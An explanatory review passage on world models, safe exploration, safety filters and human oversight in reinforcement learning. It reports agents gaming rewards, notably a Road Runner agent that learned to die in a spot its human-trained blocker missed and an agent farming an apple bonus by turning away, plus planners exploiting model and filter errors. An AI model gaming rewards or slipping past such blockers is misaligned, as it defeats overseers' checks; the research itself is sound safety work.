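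Starting from real states makes short rollouts practical. An agent that branches from a remembered state near the end of a task can practise the ending in a few imagined steps, while one that always imagines from the beginning needs a rollout as long as the task. But somebody must first have taken the real steps that led to the remembered state.

A single rollout length k is also a compromise, since a model may be reliable in familiar states and unreliable elsewhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies the method of Janner and colleagues by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting its rollouts to match. Like the gate in the self-driving system, this adjustment controls only how far the agent imagines.

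### How planning finds a model's mistakes

A rollout runs into the model's errors by chance. A planner makes these errors more harmful because it compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. That action may look best only because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose an agent considers ten migrations that are all worth 0, and its model estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 1.5. With 100 candidates, the highest will average about 2.5. If the agent picks the migration with the highest estimate, it gains nothing, and considering more options widens the average gap between the estimated and actual value. Researchers call this model exploitation when a learned policy comes to depend on the errors. For example, a simulated robot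 might learn to move in a way that works only because the model gets friction wrong.

Short rollouts limit the problem because they give a policy fewer inaccurate states to exploit. Another common remedy is an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. Janner and colleagues chose a member of their ensemble at random for each prediction, so a policy could not exploit one member's mistake for long. On the hopping robot, the policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would have made it overestimate them.

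A planner can also penalize disagreement within the ensemble. It might score each plan by the average prediction minus the standard deviation:

| Plan | Five models' predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| B | 20, 2, 15, 1, 12 | 10 | 7.4 | 2.6 |

Plan B has the better average, but the planner picks plan A because the models' predictions for it agree. Some safety filters similarly allow for model error by using a wider margin where the model is uncertain.

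Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. If no training example contains a surname like "van Dyke", all five models could predict that splitting names at the last space is harmless, and the uncertainty penalty would be close to zero. The penalty also strengthens the bias that kept Dyna-Q from its shortcut. It steers the agent away from unfamiliar actions, so the agent never collects the data that would make them familiar. Dyna-Q+ instead adds a bonus to the value of actions that the agent hasn't tried lately. The penalty is a better choice than the bonus when the agent's mistakes wouldn't be tolerable.

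### Learning from other agents' real steps

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, goes further than most in replacing real practice with imagined practice. A Dreamer agent compresses what it observes into an internal state, learns a model that predicts how that state changes, and trains its policy on rollouts inside the model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without practising in the game, learning only from existing recordings of play. Dreamer 4, whose model has 2 billion parameters, used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, yet outperformed it.

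Dreamer 4 also did better than agents trained to copy the recorded actions directly, so its imagined practice taught it something that copying did not. It is the strongest case for imagining in place of acting, because it took no real steps during training. But the recordings came from real steps that somebody else took. They had to cover the parts of the game that the agent would need, and the rules of Minecraft stay the same between the recording and the test. Neither condition is certain for an agent working on a company's database.

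### Language models as simulators

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how websites, programs and databases behave, so they can often predict the result of an action without special training. To test how reliable these predictions are, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, had agents complete tasks in an environment simulated by a language model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by that of agents that worked in the real environment from the start.

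The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of recorded attempts in each environment. The ratios cover seven agents.

| Environment | Task | Next state exactly right | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | Science experiments | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | Text adventure games | 70.6% | 0.92 |
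| WebShop | Online shopping | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to whether plans transfer. The model predicted TextWorld less accurately than WebShop, yet its TextWorld plans transferred much better. One reason is that the same TextWorld state can have several correct descriptions, and the accuracy test accepts only one. WebShop plans transferred less well mainly because the search results are too varied for the model to predict. When Li and colleagues began the rollouts with real search results, which took one read-only step to get, the ratio for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

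The model also did worse with agents unlike GPT-4o, which had produced all of its training recordings. In SciWorld, a model trained on a small set of those recordings gave a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, a weaker agent that tended to get into situations the recordings didn't cover. Replacing some of the recordings with ones from three other agents raised the ratio to 0.81, even though GPT-4o mini was not among the three.

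*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a prediction can be nearly perfect and still useless. If a predicted shopping page is right in every detail but leaves out the product the agent needs, the agent will do the wrong thing. The paper compares such pages with others that kept the product but lost several irrelevant ones. The useless pages scored 0.96 on a standard measure of word overlap, and the useful ones scored 0.80. GPT-4o, judging the pages' content, also preferred the useless ones.

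Their remedy was to train the simulator on the decisions its predictions lead to. A separate language model, which stays fixed during training, estimates how likely the next recorded action is after the real page and after the predicted page. The closer the two estimates are, the higher the simulator's reward. The simulator also loses reward if its page makes the recorded action more obvious than the real page does, because that would make the task look easier than it is.

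Huang and colleagues then took the tasks that an agent could solve in the real shop and measured what share it still solved when it planned in the simulator. The new training raised this share from 34.5% to 48.3% for a small open-weight agent and from 76% to 84% for GPT-4o, but by only one percentage point for GPT-5. Accuracy on single steps barely changed, at 79.2%. Even after this training, GPT-4o lost about one in six of the tasks it could otherwise do. The reward also covers only actions that appear in the recordings, so it gives little assurance about actions that nobody has tried.

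Computer interfaces show a similar gap between single steps and whole plans. In *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), three language models picked the true result of an action from two similar screens 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the models wrote a full procedure for a task, it matched the documented one only 50% to 65% of the time. With a relevant tutorial, this rose to between 85% and 95%. The test had only 40 tasks and a language model judged the matches, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

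Tutorials also made longer rollouts useful. Mei and colleagues let agents imagine one to four steps before each action on websites and desktop programs. Without tutorials, the success rate stopped improving after two imagined steps and then fell, while with tutorials it peaked at about three. The models in these tests are now several generations old, and newer ones probably contain more information about common software. But a tutorial, like a real search result, supplies facts about a particular system that a general model may never have been trained on.

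### When other people act too

In all these tests, nothing happened unless the agent acted. A live database has other users, and past records don't show what they will do next. The game Diplomacy isolates the difficulty of predicting other people's actions because its rules are fixed and a program called the game engine can work out the true result of any set of orders.

Ni and colleagues compared predictions made with and without the other players' orders. With 20,000 training examples, the larger of their two main models predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it had everyone's orders, but only 20.8% when it had just the agent's own. With sixteen times as much data, its accuracy rose to 93.8% with everyone's orders, but only to 24.4% with the agent's alone. The extra data taught the model the rules of the game almost completely, but helped it little in guessing what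 six opponents would do. In the phases where armies move and fight, the model was right less than 2% of the time without the opponents' orders.

They then tested how this affects plans. An agent played ten phases from each of 500 starting positions, and succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories players compete for) as it had at the start. It played each game once in the real engine and once inside a language model that was given only the agent's orders. Ni and colleagues then replayed the orders from the imagined games in the real engine, where the opponents responded to the actual board.

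| World model | Success inside the model | Same plans replayed in the engine | Playing in the engine from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 65.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Diplomacy | 82.8% | 42.2% | 65.0% |

With OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol as the simulator, more than half of the apparent successes disappeared. An agent that trusted the simulation would have expected much better results than usual and gotten much worse ones.

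The replay is a demanding test because the agent had to follow its ten-phase script even after the real board had diverged from the imagined one. An agent that took one real step, looked at the board and planned again could have corrected some of the resulting errors. However, the opponents in this experiment followed a program that always responds to the same board in the same way. A perfect simulator would therefore have predicted their moves, and the replayed plans would have done as well as direct play.

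As the agent considered more candidate moves, the predicted gain from the move it ranked highest kept rising but the real gain hardly changed, as model exploitation would predict. When the model also received the opponents' actual orders, considering more candidates did improve the agent's play, and with ten candidates a well-trained model was nearly as useful as the engine. The search method therefore worked as long as the model had the missing facts. Ni and colleagues suggest planning against a range of possible responses instead of a single prediction. Forecasts of safety violations face the same difficulty when the harm depends on what other people do.

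A simulator that misjudges plans can still provide useful practice. Ni and colleagues trained a new policy to copy the agent's moves from successful games, some of which took place in the engine and some inside a language model. They then tested each policy from 200 starting positions:

| Training games | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
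| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |

Adding 1,000 imagined games to 1,000 real ones helped almost as much as adding 1,000 more real ones, but 2,000 imagined games alone did only as well as 1,000 real ones. The mixture resembles Dyna, in which real steps keep the learner accurate about the true environment and imagined steps let it learn more from each real one. Even the policy trained only on imagined games depended on real play, because its simulator had learned from 320,000 moves recorded in games between people.

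## How can a learner avoid mistakes it cannot undo?

An agent needs to act in the world to correct its world model, but some actions lead into traps it cannot escape. If nothing it can observe beforehand distinguishes a trap from an opportunity, no learner can both try everything and stay safe.

Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors. The left door leads to a room where it can earn half a point a day for as long as it likes. The right door locks behind the agent and leads either to a room where it earns one point a day forever or to a pit where it earns nothing. The agent can't tell which from outside. If it goes through the right door and finds the pit, it earns half a point a day less than it could have. If it stays away and the better room was there, it loses the same amount. An agent that goes through with probability q loses 0.5q a day on average if there is a pit and 0.5(1 − q)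 if there isn't, so the larger of these losses is always at least 0.25. Simulating the choice doesn't help, because the agent's model contains no data from behind the right door.

Theorists often ask only that a learner eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Under this standard, called asymptotic optimality, an agent has reason to take risks it cannot undo. Suppose a door might lead to a better room or to a pit with no way out. An agent that falls into the pit meets the standard at once, because every action there is equally bad. If the better room is behind the door, an agent that never opens it never meets the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure.

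Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an asymptotically optimal agent is certain to end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitated. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal rewards forever. Suppose the agent tries a dangerous behaviour ten times and then gives it up for good. In another possible environment, everything is the same up to that point, but the eleventh try brings maximal rewards forever. The agent cannot rule this out from what it has seen, so to be optimal in every environment it has to keep trying. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 tries is at most 37%, and of surviving 500, below 1%.

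An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown time, after which it gives 1. The agent starts with even odds that the second action will never give a reward. Trying it once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if a try at step 100 fails, another try has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent should give up. Weighing possibilities this way is much safer, but it relies on the agent's initial beliefs. In the two-door example, the agent would go through the right-hand door whenever it thought the better room was more likely than the pit.

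Practical methods for safe exploration also need a prior assumption or an outside source of information. Cohen and colleagues' agent leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The methods below try to let the agent explore for itself.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as being able to get home. Most earlier exploration methods assumed that the environment was ergodic, meaning that an agent could get from any state to any other, so that every mistake was recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel instead require the agent to preserve this property as it explores. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

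Pr(π_r leads from S_T back to the home state) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. A single return policy has to work across all the possibilities, because the agent won't know which one is true. For example, an agent might know that one of two backup files is good without knowing which. If restoring the wrong file erases the other, a way back exists, but the agent can't rely on finding it.

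Listing forbidden states also isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often a policy visits a state. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a policy can visit a state a few times and still be safe, but a policy that keeps going back is certain to end up trapped. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so exact answers are impractical for large problems. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which guarantees the chosen level of safety but rules out some safe policies.

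The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each policy reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in uncertainty |
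|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The 70% rover learned the most, but its policy allowed up to a 30% chance that it couldn't return when recalled. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet. A rover that planned with average predictions, ignoring how uncertain they were, did as badly as the one with no requirement, even when it was required to have a 98% chance of being able to return.

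The rover could judge a slope before driving onto it because it had a rough satellite map and could measure heights from a distance. The method depends on this kind of advance knowledge, and it would not help with the two doors.

### Starting from safe ground

Even without a map, an agent may know a few safe actions and can sometimes assume that similar actions have similar results. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system's settings, uses this assumption to work outward from settings known to be safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends this approach to agents that move between states, and requires that the agent be able to return to states known to be safe.

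Suppose a rover can cross slopes of up to 30 degrees, and its designers assume that the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. If the rover measures a slope of 10 degrees, all the ground within 10 metres must be safe. It can drive to the edge of that circle and measure again. If the slope there is 16 degrees, the ground within 7 metres of the new spot is also safe, which extends the known safe area.

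A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, makes this reasoning less rigid. It uses past measurements to predict the value at an untried point, with an uncertainty range that widens with distance from the data. The agent tries a point only if even the pessimistic end of the range is safe.

These methods need a safe starting point and a correct assumption about smoothness. A sheer crater wall would break the rover's 2-degree rule. The rover also never reaches good ground beyond a ridge it can't cross safely. The methods are a poor fit for database commands, because two commands that look almost identical can do completely different things. In the July incident, the planning command would have been harmless with a different address.

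Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues applied a similar approach to robot control in 2017. Their safe set is a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller can bring the system back to equilibrium. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues object that computing such a region requires prior knowledge of how the environment behaves.

### Learning what can be undone

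Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had agents learn the way back from experience. Each agent trains two policies, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns the agent to its starting state. Before a forward action runs, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. It allows the action only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset estimates the probability that a reset will succeed after a given action. When the estimate is too low, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. A person has to reset the environment only if the reset policy repeatedly fails.

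In a simulated task where a robot arm could knock a puck out of reach, the method learned more slowly than ordinary training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. With a simulated cheetah running along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward, probably because the cheetah spent less time stuck at the bottom. In a small grid, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The estimates have to come from an ensemble, because with a single network the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many resets.

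Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. Because the agent learns from its early failures, the method suits tasks where someone can repair the damage.

Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility without training a reset policy. They define an action's degree of reversibility within K steps as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the original state in that time. This is hard to calculate, so they use the order of events as a substitute. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass that falls off a table and shatters. The whole glass always comes before the broken one,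 so anyone shown the two scenes can tell which came first. When a rubber ball bounces, a high position is as likely to come before a low one as after it.

One method trains a neural network to predict which of two observations from the agent's experience came first. If the network is confident enough in the order, the agent treats the change between them as irreversible. This requires no reward or human labels, but the network can misclassify a reversible change that the agent usually makes in only one direction. For example, if an agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, it might treat going from the kitchen to the hall as irreversible, even though it could walk back.

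Grinsztajn and colleagues address this by assuming the agent behaves somewhat randomly. If it takes every available action with probability at least ρ, then any action it can undo in K steps will have an estimated reversibility of at least ρᴷ/2. This guarantee weakens quickly as K grows. With a ρ of 0.025 and an action that takes five steps to undo, the minimum is about five in a billion, which no network could distinguish from zero. In practice, the designer has to choose a threshold that works. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes using one threshold for every situation and drawing the network's training pairs from a fixed time window. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how reversible each action has been.

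The estimate can serve as either a penalty or a permission check. With a check, the agent keeps choosing until it finds an action that seems reversible enough. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, even an agent that chose actions at random kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps with this check, while standard agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000. But a strict check would be too restrictive in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one irreversible push. An agent that was only penalized for such pushes solved nearly every level.

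### Stopping before the ledge

A robot often only needs to be able to stop in time, not to return to where it started. Before every action, a safety filter can check that the robot will still be able to stop in time.

Suppose a robot is 1.0 m from a ledge. It can brake at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, and its designers allow 0.1 m for errors in the model. If the robot asks to travel at speed v until the next decision, the distance it needs is

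0.2v + v²/2 + 0.1

| Speed | Travel before next decision | Braking distance | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.3 m | 1.125 m | 0.1 m | 1.525 m |

At this distance, the filter allows speeds up to about 1.16 m/s, so it allows 1.0 m/s and blocks 1.5 m/s. If the robot continues at 1.0 m/s, it is 0.8 m from the ledge at the next decision, which is just far enough for the filter to allow that speed again. At the following decision it is 0.6 m away, so the filter blocks that speed and applies the brakes, and the robot stops 0.1 m from the ledge.

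The filter has to run from the start. A robot already moving at 1.5 m/s when it is 1.0 m from the ledge will go over even if it brakes immediately, because it needs 1.125 m to stop. The filter would have made the robot slow down earlier.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe the general version of a safety filter. The designer chooses a backup policy, such as braking. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, started there, avoids every failure and ends somewhere it can stay safe. The filter allows an action only if the next state is recoverable, and otherwise runs the backup. Running the backup from a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state, so a robot that starts in a recoverable state stays safe.

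This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², the filter still lets it get within 0.6 m of the ledge at 1.0 m/s. The robot then needs 1.0 m to stop, so it goes over the ledge despite the 0.1 m margin.

### Learning caution from imagined disasters

A safety filter blocks dangerous proposals, but training can also make the planner less likely to propose them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) do this with imagined rollouts in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their agent can learn to slow down by driving off an imaginary ledge many times, without falling off a real one.

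The designer specifies which states count as violations, such as being over the edge. The agent must work out which other states are irrecoverable, meaning that they lead to a violation whatever the agent does. The robot moving at 1.5 m/s a metre from the ledge is in such a state. The method assumes that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps, H*. If the robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, it either stops or falls within 1.5 seconds of braking, so H* is eight steps.

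In training, a violation lasts forever and gives a reward of −C at every step. Thomas and colleagues show that the best policy will always choose a safe action when one exists if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards and γ is the discount factor. The most an unsafe action can earn is r_max for H* steps, followed by −C forever. A safe action lets the agent earn at least r_min forever. The condition makes the first total smaller than the second.

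With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot needs a penalty of about 0.084 per step, which totals 8.4 over an infinite future after discounting. If a violation could take 100 steps to occur, the penalty would have to exceed 1.73 per step, because the robot discounts distant harm and has longer to collect rewards before it.

To allow for errors in the model, the full proof assumes that the model predicts a set of possible next states that includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst of them. It also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The proof doesn't cover the program Thomas and colleagues tested, which averaged the predictions of an ensemble because planning for the worst was too cautious and made the agent explore less.

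That program built on the short-rollout method of Janner and colleagues. On four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or flipping over, it earned rewards similar to or better than those of several safe learning methods that don't use a world model, with "a fraction of the violations". The paper graphs the totals but gives no exact counts. The original method, which has no penalty, learned about as quickly but had more violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts with a penalty large enough to guarantee safety and then adjusts it using real feedback.

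*SafeDreamer* (2023) adds similar caution to the Dreamer agents. The agent learns to predict both reward and harm during rollouts inside its world model. An adjustable weight, called a Lagrangian multiplier, determines how heavily the predicted harm counts against the reward. In methods of this kind, the weight rises when the agent exceeds its limit on harm and falls when it stays below it.

Both approaches can still cause real violations because they collect their first data with a random policy, then train on predictions from a model built from little real-world data. Penalizing violations also only affects how the planner ranks actions, so a safety filter would still be useful as a separate check.

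### Filters that work from camera images

The filter in the ledge example had the exact positions of the robot and the ledge. A robot with a camera has to infer them from images. Latent safety filters use a world model that, like Dreamer's, compresses the robot's observations into a representation called a latent, which the filters use to check whether an action is safe.

This lets a filter handle dangers that are hard to describe with equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used one to stop a real robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. When a person controlled the arm without the filter, they lifted the bag by its closed end too quickly and spilled the sweets. The filter slowed the arm when the person tried to move the bag from side to side. The same filter also worked with two learned policies, one strong and one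 weak, without retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new danger by supplying an image of it.

Filters don't have to stop agents from doing useful things, though that is the most common objection to them. Oh (2025) proves in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that if the filter is permissive enough, an agent that trains and runs behind it can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training and finished with rewards at least as high as those of unfiltered agents.

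The result depends on having a permissive filter, and a filter that works from images may not be one. Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball towards a goal. A block appeared in a random place each time, and the filter could detect it only from the camera. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. The three filters differed in how they processed the images:

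- The first used the planner's own latent, from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The second used the latent of a world model that also learned to predict which actions were safe.
- The third used a separate encoder, trained only to recognize danger.

To compare the filters fairly, Mootz and colleagues set each one to miss about 2% of dangerous actions. They had each filter score how dangerous 598 such actions looked, none of which it had trained on, and set its threshold at the 11th-lowest score. In the table below, the first three columns come from recorded actions and the rest from runs with the planner.

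| Filter | Missed, all dangers | Missed, block dangers | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | — | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The first two filters prevented most collisions, but they stopped the planner so often that it reached only about half as many goals. The filter with the separate encoder reduced the share of runs that ended in a collision from 48% to 7%, and the ball still reached as many goals as it did with no filter. The ball hit walls more often with this filter than with the others, perhaps because it kept moving for longer. In the planner runs, this filter used a slightly different classifier, which rejected 19% of safe actions.

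The same results show that a low overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one kind of danger. The filter on the planner's latent met its 2% target but missed 15.3% of the dangers caused by the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, it never both allowed the safe action and refused the dangerous one. The latent had lost the block, even though it was visible in the images. The filter with the separate encoder got 86% of the pairs right, while adding safety labels to the world model's own training got only 10% right.

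These figures come from one simulated maze, and the 2% target applies to random actions like those in the recordings. A planner chooses its actions, so it could favour ones that the filter wrongly marks as safe, much as it can exploit errors in a world model. Mootz and colleagues leave a guarantee for planned actions to future work.

A filter that relies on imagined futures can also fail in situations unfamiliar to the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the model may then wrongly predict a harmless future, and proposes making the filter account for the model's uncertainty. Neither this nor a separate encoder can help with a danger that the camera doesn't show.

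Both the maze and Skittles filters also needed examples of failure. Roughly 30,000 of the maze's 180,000 recorded actions (about 17%) led to a collision, either immediately or while the ball was braking. These collisions were harmless because they happened in a simulator. For the Skittles filter, people labelled images in which the robot had broken the safety rule, so some sweets had to be spilled before the filter could learn to prevent spills.

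## Can people teach an agent about danger without the danger happening?

People can often recognize a danger before it does any harm. Someone watching a robot arm, for example, can tell that an open bag is about to spill. They can teach the agent about such dangers by judging behaviour it has only simulated, by blocking dangerous actions as it attempts them, or by stepping in when it asks for help.

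### Judging imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST. It works as follows:

1. The agent trains a world model on real experience.
2. A search program uses the model to create imagined trajectories that would be informative for a person to judge.
3. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
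4. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the labels. This is the reward model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
6. The agent acts for real, using the world model to predict what will happen and the reward model to judge it.

In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) scores how informative the trajectory is, p(τ) is how likely it is according to the world model, and λ sets how much realism matters. The program uses four versions of J. One favours trajectories on which the ensemble's predictions disagree, and another favours trajectories unlike any the person has already labelled. A third favours the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger that are rare in ordinary experience. The fourth favours the highest predicted reward, as a planner would. The resulting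 trajectories might exploit the reward model's mistakes, but a person sees them before the agent acts on them.

In a simple navigation task, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that requested labels only for real behaviour failed 75% of the time. The conditions were favourable, however, because programs that always gave the right label stood in for people, the world model was hand-written, and the agent started far from the trap in training but close to it in testing. When the agent started in the same place in both, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

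Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, ran a harder test with real people and a world model learned from images. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Reddy and colleagues had trained their models on random exploration, which can be unsafe, so Rahtz and colleagues used human play. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall. Contractors then spent another ten hours judging 700 clips generated by the world model. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing, and they dropped the curve to the minimum whenever the agent got too close to the edge.

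The finished agent ate two apples on average, while an agent moving at random ate one and fell in about half its attempts. A standard learner with no world model ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times during training. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who slipped while recording.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, trained new models and collected new judgements, the agent was about as safe as before. This was probably because the contractors marked the agent down for approaching the edge, so the world model only had to show the edge.

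### What the imagined scenes leave out

A person can only judge what the world model shows. In the 3D study, apples sometimes shimmered in and out of view, and long clips could turn into a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to give a neutral score when a clip was too blurry to follow. That score is reasonable when a person can't tell what happened, but it could train the reward model to treat a blurred danger as harmless.

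Making the clips more realistic doesn't fully solve this. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results by allowing only trajectories that were possible under the world model, because people would struggle to interpret the others. In the navigation task, they had to drop the realism requirement so that the program could place the agent near a trap it would rarely have reached in training. A strict requirement could therefore exclude the unusual events that most need a person's judgement.

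Some dangers also give no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, which is safe until the grip opens. They suggest training the model on plastic cups and hoping the lesson carries over. Deleting a database column is similar, since the data is intact until the command runs. A person shown the prediction "one column removed" could still object, but only if they knew the billing program needed that column.

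People can also miss a fault in a part of the system that the clips don't test. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the software gave when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for informative clips used only the learned rewards, so it didn't target ways to exploit the bonus.

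### Blocking actions as they happen

A person watching the real environment can block dangerous actions without a world model. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games, slowed down so the person had time to react. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over as a permanent "blocker". The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophic actions as possible, accepting some false alarms.

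| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

The blocker had to stay in place permanently. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were free to cause catastrophes but received large penalties for them, and these agents never completely stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. When the researchers turned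 off learning and made the agent always pick its preferred action, it stopped attempting catastrophes.

Road Runner was harder because an agent could raise its score by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which the blocker did not detect. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

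All three games were also chosen because a person could prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. If a robot could be moving too fast to stop before a ledge, a person has to intervene earlier, which takes a better understanding of what will happen next.

The biggest obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that cautious from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or more than a year of full-time work.

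A safer agent can make it harder to train a blocker, because it provides fewer examples of what to block. Saunders and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to stop them. Similarly, ReQueST searches for imagined trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, so a person doesn't have to wait for rare mistakes.

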